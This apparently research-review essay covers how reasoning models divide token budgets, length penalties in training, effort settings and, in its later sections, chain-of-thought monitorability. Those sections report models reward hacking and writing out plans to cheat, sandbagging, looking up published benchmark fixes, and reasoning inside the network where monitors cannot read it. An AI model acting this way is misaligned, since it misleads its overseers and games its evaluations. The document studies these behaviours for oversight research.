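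With the 80% budget, the most common cause of misses for four models was stopping after partial progress. It accounted for 67% of misses for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 55% for GPT-5.5. This looks like underthinking, since each model had solved the same problems when given them alone. It also fits Rodionov and colleagues' finding that models do less work on each question when a prompt contains two.

Wang and colleagues then tried fixed rules that a real system could use because they don't require knowing the answers. One rule required the agent to take one action on every problem before taking a second on any. A stricter version also limited how often the agent could recheck a finished answer. The table shows the average number of correct answers per contest on the 20% budget.

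| Model and domain | Actions allowed | No rule | Try every problem first | Also limit rechecking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming | 7 | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 |
| GLM-5.2, programming | 7 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 |
| Hy-3, programming | 8 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mathematics | 2 | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 |
| GLM-5.2, mathematics | 3 | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 |
| Hy-3, mathematics | 2 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 |
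| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, puzzles | 2 | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 |
| GLM-5.2, puzzles | 2 | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
| Hy-3, puzzles | 2 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The programming results are the study's best evidence that models divided their budgets badly, because a simple rule did better with the same number of actions and no hindsight. In one contest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used six of its seven actions on the first two problems and solved only two. Under the stricter rule, it tried all six problems and solved four.

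Results in the other domains were mixed. Wang and colleagues suggest that compiling and testing a program gives an agent better information about where further work would help. The size of the budget is a simpler explanation. With two or three actions for six problems, an agent can't try every problem, so the rule has little to improve.

These contests measure how agents ration tool use more than how they ration reasoning. Only actions that run a computation count against the budget, so an agent can reason for any length of time between them.

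### Too much text in the prompt

Models can evidently find and solve the right problem in a prompt that contains six, so distraction by the other problem statements is probably not the main reason for low contest scores. Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, with a generous budget. Accuracy was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than when the models saw the problem alone, and the largest drop was 8.3 points.

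This doesn't rule out the effect that Rodionov and colleagues found with pairs of questions, which occurred without a shared budget. Part of the loss in the contests may therefore come from a general tendency to check less, rather than from allocating tokens poorly. An experimenter could separate the two by running the same contests with a budget too large to limit the model.

### Not knowing what a problem will cost

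Models may also be unable to track how many tokens they have used. Fan and colleagues told the models the total budget but gave them no running count of tokens used. Carlon and colleagues had already found that changing a stated limit barely changes how much a model writes.

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tests whether models can predict how many tokens problems will take. A model reads up to 30 problems and, before solving any, submits a plan listing which to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens each should get. The budget is half the tokens the model used when it solved all the problems separately. *TRIAGE* scores the plan using the results of those separate runs. A score of 0 matches the average for a random order, and 1 matches the best plan possible with full knowledge.

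Across 20 models in 30 configurations, plans scored an average of 0.10 when the token amounts were only advisory, so the models chose and ordered problems slightly better than chance. When the amounts were binding, the average fell to −0.60. Binding amounts are a harsh test, because a plan that gives a problem one token too few loses both the point and the tokens, while the random orders are charged only the tokens each problem was recorded as using. But the models' amounts were also worse than an equal split, which closed 57% of the gap between the two averages without changing the choice or order of problems.

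Attempts at impossible problems don't fully explain why the plans were bad. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta repeated the test with ten configurations on sets of problems that each model had already solved. When the amounts were binding, the plans still did worse than random in 66 of 71 sets.

Poor forecasts of token use can explain why a model runs out of tokens or starts a question it has too few tokens left to finish, but not why it gives so little weight to points. A model doesn't need to estimate token counts to choose a 15-point question over a 1-point question that seems about as difficult. *TRIAGE* provides no evidence about this failure because every problem in it is worth one point.

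### Lack of practice

Training could also be responsible. If a model learns from one problem at a time, with a separate limit for each, training doesn't reward it for saving tokens for the next problem. The hypothesis that models are *optimal for the training reward* would then not predict any particular skill at dividing a budget.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, showed that a small model can learn some of this skill. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a conventional model, sets of three mathematics problems to answer in a fixed order. They taught it to predict, before each problem, a range for the number of tokens the solution would need, and to skip problems it usually got wrong. They then used reinforcement learning with a shared budget of 1,024 tokens, rewarding correct answers when the predicted range was also right.

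In the hardest test, the budget was 512 tokens and the difficult problems came first. The original model averaged 0.15 correct answers out of three in that order, and 0.55 when the easy problems came first. After training, it averaged 0.93 with the difficult problems first and 1.08 with the easy ones first, so the order mattered much less. The original model had spent most of its tokens on the early problems, while the trained one kept more for the later ones.

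Predicting token use explained only part of the improvement. Fine-tuning on correct solutions without these predictions had already raised the score on the hardest test to 0.76. With 1,024 tokens, a version trained without the predictions did slightly better than the full method. The trained model also beat the original by about 15 percentage points when three problems shared 4,096 tokens, so it had become better at solving the problems as well as at dividing a budget.

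If lack of practice is the reason, the exams are weaker evidence against *optimal for the training reward*. They are still evidence against *optimal for the user*, because the user stated the goal and the model mostly ignored the part that was easiest to use. They are also evidence against *weighing costs during the run*, at least for scattered point values, since a model would need those values to compare the value of continuing with the value of moving on. Training a model to respond to a penalty for each token might not fix this, because it could learn to be brief on every question without learning to choose between questions.

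### Giving the decision to a separate controller

Another approach is to separate deciding what to work on from doing the work. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with workers that attempt parts of a task and a controller that directs them. After each round, the controller updates a short summary of progress, proposes possible next steps, assesses which is worth the budget it would use, and sends instructions to the workers. The same underlying model is used for both the controller and the workers, and their calls come out of the same budget.

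This is close to what Russell and Wefald meant by metareasoning, although the controller judges the value of each option in words rather than calculating it. Each run had a single task, so the controller divided effort among approaches to that task, not among separately scored problems.

Dahal and colleagues compared this system with one that had the same workers but chose each action in a single call, using the full history of the run. They tested both systems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on four benchmarks. At the largest budgets, the system with the separate controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by about 4 percentage points on average. On a benchmark where agents rebuild whole programs, GPT-5.5 had the largest gain, from 63.7% to 71.5%.

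With GPT-5.5 on the program-rebuilding benchmark, systems with equal budgets used very different amounts of them. The simpler system stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the systems with a separate controller used nearly all of theirs. Part of the improvement may therefore come from making more calls, though extra calls don't always help much. With Opus 4.8, the simpler system roughly doubled its calls as its budget grew from 400 to 1,200, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

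The controller did worse than the simpler system when calls were scarce. On the same benchmark with a budget of 400 calls, it scored 56.6% with Opus 4.8, about six points below the simpler system. Using calls to decide what to do next improved results only on long runs.

A controller also needs some sign of where further work will help, and plausible signs can be unreliable. In *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) expected extra reasoning to help most on probability questions where the evidence was weak, but found no reliable difference. Dahal and colleagues' controller had better information because it could read the work already done. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad proofs, it ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 88% of the time, compared with 55% when proofs were ranked by the workers' confidence in their own work.

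### What shared budgets do to capability scores

A score from a shared budget reflects both how well a model solves problems and how well it divides its effort. Someone who wants to know what a model can do should therefore give each problem its own budget, or report results for both shared and separate budgets. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score rose by more than half when Wang and colleagues made it try every problem first. An evaluator who saw only the original score would have underestimated what the model could do with this simple rule. This matters particularly for tests of dangerous capabilities, because someone misusing the model could add such a rule too.

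Even with one problem at a time, a tight limit favours models that write concisely. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models with limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Without a tight limit, their average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. How well a model maintained its performance under tighter limits depended more on its normal token use than on its accuracy without such limits. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by basing each budget on the model's normal use, but this made the budgets very different in absolute size. In one condition, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract puzzles, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 15,500.

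There is little evidence on whether better problem solvers are also better at dividing a budget. Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's gap to the oracle and its score on an index of more than 50 benchmarks, but they compared only five models, too few to rule out a substantial relationship.

The evidence about stated points covers a narrow range of models. Fan and colleagues tested five open models from 2025, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two preview versions of DeepSeek-V4. Wang and colleagues tested more capable systems from the first half of 2026, but gave every problem the same value. They also switched off extended reasoning in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because the providers don't show the full traces, so their results for those two models are weak evidence of how either would divide a budget while reasoning at length.

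## Putting a price on thinking during training and use

Developers can train a model to use fewer tokens by subtracting a penalty for each token from the training reward. If the model's effort is *optimal for the training reward*, a larger penalty should make it write less, cutting first the text that adds least to its accuracy.

### Rational Metareasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, were the first to build the value of computation into a language model's training reward. For a question x with the right answer y, a trace z earns

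R = log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ·l(z)

P(y | z, x) is the probability that the model gives the right answer after writing the trace, and P(y | x) is the probability that it does so with no trace. The difference between their logarithms measures how much the trace helped. l(z) is the length of the trace in tokens, and γ is the penalty per token.

De Sabbata and colleagues set the per-token penalty γ to 0.1, so ten extra tokens are worthwhile only if they make the right answer about 2.7 times as likely. Raising the chance of the right answer from 40% to 99% justifies only nine extra tokens, so between two traces that both reach the right answer, the shorter one nearly always scores higher. Mistakes still matter, because making the right answer ten thousand times less likely lowers a trace's score as much as adding 92 tokens.

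The training method is expert iteration, in which a model learns from its own best attempts. The model writes four traces for each question. The researchers discard those that score below the average for that question, fine-tune the original model on the rest, and use the fine-tuned model to write new traces. They repeat this for five rounds.

The term P(y | x) is the same for all four traces on a question, so it cancels when the method subtracts the average and has no effect on which traces survive. Training therefore favours the best of the four without testing whether writing a trace was better than answering at once, which is what the value of computation is meant to measure.

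De Sabbata and colleagues trained two small Llama models on science, commonsense, mathematics and logic questions. They compared their method, Rational Metareasoning, with STaR, an earlier form of expert iteration that keeps traces leading to right answers whatever their length. Rational Metareasoning used 23% fewer tokens than STaR with the 3-billion-parameter model and 32% fewer with the 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy was slightly higher with both (50.1% against 47.4%, and 63.5% against 61.9%), but the confidence intervals overlap.

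A model could save tokens just by shortening its reasoning on every question. To check for this, they separated the questions the original model could answer without reasoning from those it could not. The table shows the average trace length in tokens.

| Model | Method | Reasoning not needed | Reasoning needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 128 | 195 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rational Metareasoning | 72 | 145 |
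| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 130 | 202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rational Metareasoning | 89 | 139 |

The smaller model's traces were 44% shorter than STaR's where reasoning wasn't needed and 26% shorter where it was, which looks like better allocation. The larger model's traces were 31% shorter in both cases, so it may only have learned to be brief. The larger model also scored lower than STaR on a general-knowledge test outside its training (36.4% against 40.2%), while the smaller model scored slightly higher than its STaR counterpart.

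### Length penalties in reinforcement learning

These traces were only a few hundred tokens long. Later methods apply penalties during reinforcement learning, to models that write thousands of tokens. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with several kinds of penalty at different strengths. One of them, called ALP, uses the reward

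R = correct − β · length · max(accuracy, 1/G)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, β sets the strength of the penalty, G is the number of answers the model samples for each question, and "accuracy" is the share of those answers that are right. The penalty per token is therefore larger on questions the model usually gets right. A user pays the same for every token, so a model optimal for this reward would still write too much on hard questions compared with easy ones.

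Varying the penalty produced models with a wide range of average output lengths. On the 2024 AIME, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. This is surprising because a model trained only for accuracy should end up at least as accurate as one also trained to save tokens. The unpenalised training run had evidently not found the best policy for its own reward, at least on these problems.

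The same model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME kept rising with trace length, from 13.3% to 21.5%. Nohara and colleagues think the 2025 problems were hard enough to need the longest traces. But each set has only 30 problems, so a few unusual ones could produce either pattern.

They also found that the most common answer among many samples kept improving as traces got longer, even at lengths where average accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. Longer reasoning made the most common answer more likely to be right, but it also scattered the other answers more widely. The best trace length is therefore longer for a user who takes a majority vote than for one who samples a single answer.

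Some rewards penalize length only in right answers, so that the model doesn't learn to stop reasoning too early. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward to train a separate controller with 4 billion parameters. At paragraph breaks, the controller reads the trace and can let the reasoning model continue or tell it to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or finish. A right answer gets a bonus for being shorter than other right answers to the same problem, while every wrong answer gets the same penalty whatever its length.

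With a 7-billion-parameter model from the R1 family, the controller cut output by 53.3% and raised average accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. It also worked with models that weren't used in its training. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it cut output by 46% with almost no change in accuracy. A much larger language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did worse as the controller without training for the task, so a model that is good at solving problems isn't automatically good at deciding when to stop.

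A model whose effort is optimal for this kind of reward should stop soon after succeeding, but abandoning a hopeless problem early would not increase its reward.

### When the penalty's size stops mattering

Many of these methods use GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and converts each answer's reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely and those in answers with negative advantages less likely. *LEAD* (2026) warns that adding correctness and length together before this conversion distorts the trade-off between them.

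Suppose all four answers to a question are right, two with 500 tokens and two with 600, and the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens. The rewards are 0.995 and 0.994, which convert to advantages of +1 and −1. A penalty ten times as large gives the same advantages. On questions that the model always gets right, the pressure to be brief is therefore the same at any penalty above zero.

If two of the four answers are wrong instead, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and a difference of 100 tokens between the two right answers changes their advantages by only 0.002, a thousandth as much as before. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore concentrates the pressure to be brief on easy questions, where extra text is most likely to be useless. But it also changes the effective penalty per token, so an analyst can't simply put the developer's published penalty into the formula for t*.

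### How a training formula can lengthen wrong answers

Training can also change length when the reward doesn't mention it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found a possible source of R1's extra text in GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero. The original formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token gets the weight

A_i / |o_i|

where A_i is the advantage of answer i and |o_i| is its length in tokens.

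Suppose two wrong answers to a question each have an advantage of −1 and are identical for 99 tokens. The first then stops at token 100, while the second writes "wait" and continues to token 1,000. Dividing by answer length gives the token that ends the short answer a weight of −0.01 and "wait" a weight of −0.001. Training therefore pushes against stopping ten times as hard as against continuing. If the model was equally likely to do either, it is now more likely to continue, even though both answers were wrong. Without the division, both tokens would have a weight of −1 and the two pushes would cancel.

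For right answers, the division has the opposite effect and favours stopping. Because the advantages for each question add up to zero, the two effects cancel at any point where the model's chance of success is average and doesn't depend on whether it stops. When the trace is already going badly, most answers that pass through the same point are wrong, so the effects don't cancel and the division trains the model to keep writing. This could produce the long failures that Wang found on ARC puzzles even if the model had not estimated that more work was worthwhile.

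Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Answers grew longer during training with either formula, but only with the original did they keep growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter with the new formula, with little or no loss of accuracy. The new formula also left out the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division by length. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older method.

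The size of the effect varies. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is modest in GRPO because correct and wrong answers roughly balance in each training step. In a small comparison in *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212. Nohara and colleagues saw wrong answers become much longer than correct ones with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same question varied greatly in length. Training was stable with an R1-family model whose answer lengths varied less than half as much.

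Responses can also get shorter during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank them almost to nothing. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the division makes the training updates noisier, which gives developers a reason to keep it.

A length penalty doesn't always overcome these effects. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 for a right answer, and subtracted every answer's length as a share of the maximum. The model's answers got shorter at first with no loss of accuracy, but later grew again, mainly because the wrong ones got longer. This reward is lowest for long wrong answers, so training was moving away from the optimum. The researchers suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's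 ability to finish a solution. Their version of GRPO also divides by length, which may have contributed.

Rewarding length instead made answers longer, but later in training the growth came with more repetition. This is predictable, because the reward increases with the number of tokens, regardless of what they contain.

Their own method, CARE, decides separately for each question whether to reward shorter or longer answers. It compares the shorter half of the sampled answers with the longer half and favours whichever half is more accurate. It raised accuracy by up to 4 percentage points over plain GRPO on a 2026 mathematics competition, and it cut Qwen3-4B's average token use by up to 37% compared with the original model. However, even a sensible solver's failures tend to be longer than its successes, so CARE could penalise length on a question where the long attempts were worth making.

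*Know When to Stop* (2026) objects to token penalties in general because they penalize necessary work as much as waste. In the cost-benefit model, a penalty should treat both the same, since a user pays for both. The objection is stronger if training can't separate useful tokens from wasted ones and so removes some of each. A penalty may also change how much a trace reveals to overseers.

### A network that learned when to plan

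Even when the reward includes no penalty for thinking, thinking can take up time that a model could use to earn more reward. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained small neural networks to find a hidden goal in a maze and return to it as often as possible within 20 seconds. Each time a network reached the goal, it earned a reward and restarted from a random square. A step took 400 milliseconds. Instead of taking a step, the network could simulate a path of up to eight steps, which took 120 milliseconds and gave it no new information about the maze.

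Planning a path therefore took as long as three-tenths of a step, and was worthwhile if it saved more time than that on average. Jensen and colleagues didn't specify when the networks should plan. After 8 million training episodes, the networks planned on about 30% of occasions and found near-optimal routes.

The researchers also gave the task to 94 people, who earned a bonus for reaching the goal more often. People thought longer when they were far from the goal and before the first step from a new square. The networks planned more in the same situations, and people's thinking times rose with the probability that a network would plan.

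This comparison is closer than most between people and reasoning models, because the people and networks had nearly the same objective and the same time limit. It supports *optimal for the training reward*, since training produced selective thinking when thinking used up time that could earn rewards. It doesn't show that the networks calculated the value of a plan before making it. Planning took the same amount of time throughout training, so learning to plan in certain positions would have been enough. An experimenter could distinguish calculation from this learned habit by making planning slower after training and seeing whether the networks planned less without relearning.

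### What an effort setting changes

Effort settings let a user choose among trade-offs that a model has already learned. The clearest example of an explicit penalty on thinking is Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines. According to Raschka, its developers put a number between 0 and 1 in the prompt during training and penalized each token less when the number was higher. They have not published the sizes of the penalties.

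Other developers use different methods, summarised in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 with different length penalties and then combined them into one model. Kimi K3's developers penalised attempts that went over each problem's token budget. Qwen3 can cut off its reasoning at a limit.

Token budgets and per-token penalties should affect easy problems differently. If a model can solve a problem well within its budget, raising the budget should not make its trace longer. Lowering the penalty per token should, but only slightly on easy problems. In the worked example, cutting the penalty to a tenth makes the best trace 1.4 times as long on the easy problem and nearly seven times as long on the hard one.

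Sun and colleagues tested eight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and two sets of agent tasks. They looked at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, where extra effort could not have helped. On a software engineering benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on these tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the second-highest setting. The largest increase for any model was 42-fold. Sun and colleagues conclude that the effort setting works more like a fixed multiplier than a budget, which is hard to reconcile with Hu and Wang's view that it only limits trace length.

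The increase looks wasteful partly in hindsight, since a model can't know in advance that its first solution will pass. Sun and colleagues would also need to compare the multiplier between easy and hard tasks to show that it is fixed. Still, a 4.5-fold increase on tasks that low effort already solves is hard to justify for a user who cares about cost.

Part of the money went on extra actions. GPT-5.6 Sol made 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at the higher setting, and each call processes the growing history again. Turning reasoning off could also be expensive, because a little thinking sometimes saved many actions, as it did in the maze. On one set of tasks that it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

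### Returns to extra effort

The gains from higher settings are often small. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) compared settings within several model families. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points and the increase in tokens, inferred from their efficiency scores.

| Model | Benchmark | Change of setting | Tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
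| GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level science | High to extra high | × 1.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | Medium to extra high | × 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | Medium to extra high | × 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Programming | Medium to extra high | × 3.3 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Graduate-level science | High to maximum | × 2.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | High to maximum | × 1.6 | +2.4 |

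The two declines are weak evidence that extra effort does harm. The science benchmark has 198 questions, so DeepSeek's drop amounts to only about three questions. The gain on MMLU-Pro is more reliable because that test has about 12,000 questions, but it took nearly six times as many tokens.

Wani and colleagues found that the type of task was a better predictor than its difficulty of how much reasoning helped. Reasoning helped most where each step depended on earlier ones, as in mathematics and programming, and least where the model mainly had to recall facts. The cost-benefit model can account for this, because more thinking rarely supplies a missing fact. The response curves for factual questions therefore have a low ceiling, and extra effort is mostly wasted however hard the questions are.

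Sun and colleagues also found that a model can fail tasks at a higher effort setting that it solved at a lower one. On a set of terminal tasks, each run once per setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at extra high that it had failed at high, and failed eight that it had solved. But a follow-up with four runs found such reversals about as often as expected by chance. Measured gains can also be misleading. On the software engineering benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the published fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the fixes and restricted web access, its score at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

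The same effort label means different things for different models. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 uses medium effort by default, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 use high. Moon also compared Sonnet 5 with the setting left out and with it explicitly set to "high", which should be equivalent according to the model's documentation. Over 150 attempts at AIME problems in each condition, setting it explicitly raised the average cost by about 15%, from 7.0 to 8.0 cents. Accuracy was 91.3% with the setting left out and 92.7% with it included, a difference too small to show that either was more accurate.

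When Sun and colleagues let models choose an effort setting after reading the task, the models did no better overall than random choice. A simple rule worked better. It starts at the lowest setting and retries at the highest if an outside check finds the answer wrong. This matched or beat the highest setting in every case, with median savings of 25.3% on mathematics and 41.5% on science. But the rule allows two attempts and uses a reliable check, so the fair comparison would be with two attempts at high effort.

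Token charges may also be a smaller part of the cost than the user's waiting time. Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage. At that rate, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost for GPT-5.6 Terra on the terminal tasks. Training a model on token prices alone would therefore misstate the cost of thinking for a user who waits for the answer, and perhaps for one who leaves the model running overnight.

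### Which version of the hypothesis fits

This evidence supports a weaker form of *optimal for the training reward*. The reward is a good guide to whether effort will rise or fall but a poor guide to how much, because training can stop short of the optimum and the update formula can push responses toward lengths that the reward does not favour. A forecaster therefore needs to know both what a developer rewards and how the developer turns those rewards into updates.

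The evidence supports *optimal for the user* less well. The controller halved a model's output without lowering its average accuracy, so the model had been writing text its users didn't need. That result also bears on *weighing costs during the run*. The trained controller used information in the trace to make better stopping decisions than the reasoning model did, so the model either failed to extract that information or had never learned to act on it.

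## Forecasting how much reasoning overseers can read

Reasoning text that doesn't help the user can still help someone check the model. Developers run monitors, usually other language models, that read a reasoning model's trace and flag signs of deception or cheating. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced model for reward hacking on coding tasks, which means getting a high score without doing the intended work. GPT-4o detected reward hacking much better when it could read the trace than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. The model often wrote out its plan to cheat explicitly in the trace.

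The UK's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts about how long overseers will be able to read models' reasoning. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists reasoning traces as one of four things an overseer can examine, along with a network's internal activity, its actions and the messages AI systems send each other. The paper identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. One is that models may come to reason inside the network instead of in text, and the experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

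### When a step is worth writing down

The cost-benefit model gives a rule for when to write. Suppose that writing out a step takes n thousand tokens and raises the chance of a right answer from p_in to p_out. With v for the value of a right answer and c for the price of a thousand tokens, the step is worth writing if

v(p_out − p_in) > cn

Suppose a problem depends on one multiplication, which takes 200 tokens to write out. At the rate used in the worked example, the penalty for those tokens is 0.002. If a model gets the product right 99% of the time without writing and 99.9% of the time with it, writing raises its accuracy by 0.009. That is more than the penalty, so the model should write out the multiplication. A more capable model that is right 99.8% of the time without writing would gain only 0.001, so it should skip the working. The forecast is that models able to do more without writing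 will write less.

The rule also implies that penalizing tokens should remove the text that helps the answer least. That text may include what a monitor most needs to see, such as "the user seems to want A, so I'll choose A", because deleting this sentence might not change the answer. But the sentence is only about 20 tokens long, and removing a pointless 1,000-token check reduces the penalty fifty times as much. A mild penalty should therefore cut repetition and leave most short admissions in place, while a severe one should put both at risk.

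An overseer's interest can go into the same calculation. If m(t) is the chance that a monitor catches bad behaviour after reading t thousand tokens, and w is what catching it is worth, the best length satisfies

v·p′(t) + w·m′(t) = c

A developer who leaves out the second term will train the model to stop even when more text would help the overseer.

Anyone deriving these forecasts now already knows many of the results, so a match is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts had come first. Some related predictions did come before their tests. Korbak and others suggested in 2025 that networks that do more computation per token might need to put less of their reasoning into words. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that length limits give models an incentive to reason less. Before running tests on toy tasks in 2026, Kaufmann and others predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability.

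### What monitorability measures

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which accompanied the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor, since a better monitor can predict more from the same trace.

OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them, using three kinds of test:

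- *Intervention* tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the answer.
- *Process* tests use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and ask whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- *Outcome-property* tests ask whether the monitor can predict something about the output, such as whether the code cheats.

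*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the main score, g-mean², as sensitivity (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) multiplied by specificity (the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it chooses A in 20% of runs without a hint and in 80% with one. The hint is responsible for at least 60 of every 80 A answers, or 75%. A monitor that attributes 60% of the A answers to the hint gets a sensitivity of 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. But as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes, nobody can observe what a particular run would have done without the hint. A monitor could flag the wrong 75% of the A answers and still get a sensitivity of 1.

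*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of OpenAI's datasets and corrected a result that chance had distorted. OpenAI had run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to have an effect. When an intervention does nothing, about half of the problems will still seem to show an effect by chance, and the monitor's score then drops because it missed an influence that wasn't there. The new procedure uses 60% of the runs to pick out problems with a clear effect and the other 40% to compute the score.

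This changed the result of a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. Under the new procedure, too few problems showed a clear effect after about step 600 to report a score, because the model had largely stopped sandbagging. A falling score can therefore mean that a model is misbehaving less rather than hiding more.

Guan and colleagues also separate two reasons a trace can be inadequate for a monitor. The relevant information may be missing, or it may be present in a form the monitor can't understand. Missing information isn't always a problem. A model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4 has left out part of its computation, but any competent monitor can fill the gap. The cost-benefit rule predicts how much a model writes, but not whether the text is legible or true, except where obscurity or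 falsehood happens to raise the reward.

### A small model that writes more

OpenAI found that traces were generally easier to monitor when models reasoned for longer, and that reading the traces worked better than watching actions and outputs in almost every setting. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though scores were very low on one test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user.

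To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models with a hundredfold range of computation in their initial training, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. It ran every model at many effort settings and compared models at equal average scores on three benchmarks. A small model at high effort could roughly match a large model at low effort, and its trace was easier to monitor. However, the small model needed more computation in total and was sometimes slightly less accurate. OpenAI calls this extra computation and lost accuracy the *monitorability tax*.

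The result fits the forecast about writing less, because a larger network does more computation for each token and can leave more of the work out of the text. OpenAI gives the same explanation, but published it with the data rather than beforehand, so the fit is weak evidence that the theory can forecast. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend.

Longer traces might also help monitors because there is more to read. In another experiment, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used the hint. Reading the reasoning that these questions prompted helped monitors, especially if the original effort had been low. The models' direct replies to the questions helped less. So the models could produce more evidence about what they had done, but had not needed to write it down to finish the task, as the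 rule suggests.

This complicates the case against overthinking. Earlier experiments found that roughly half of some models' tokens came after their answer had settled. If that text helps monitors, a per-token penalty that suits the user will remove evidence that an overseer would have wanted to keep. Researchers could measure how much is lost by cutting traces where the answer settles and comparing monitors' scores on the short and full versions.

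In the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, reinforcement learning itself did little damage to monitorability, which rose early on and then changed little. Those runs don't isolate the effect of a penalty on tokens, because that would require repeating a run with the penalty changed.

### More computation inside the network

Newer results are less reassuring. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) write that OpenAI has reported GPT-6 Astra to be substantially less monitorable than its earlier models. They discuss two explanations. One is that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs less text to recover from them. The other is that Astra may be a looped network, which passes each token through the same layers several times and so does more computation before it writes anything. Slashdot's *OpenAI's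 New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that Astra uses a technique of this kind, called recurrent depth.

Either explanation would fit the forecast, because both make unwritten reasoning more effective. To test the second, Wang and colleagues increased the number of loops in two small looped models called Ouro from the usual four to six and eight. On five of the eight sets of questions, the prompt included the right answer as the user's guess, and the monitor had to check whether the model said in its trace that it had relied on the guess. In some runs, the prompt also included an instruction to hide that reliance.

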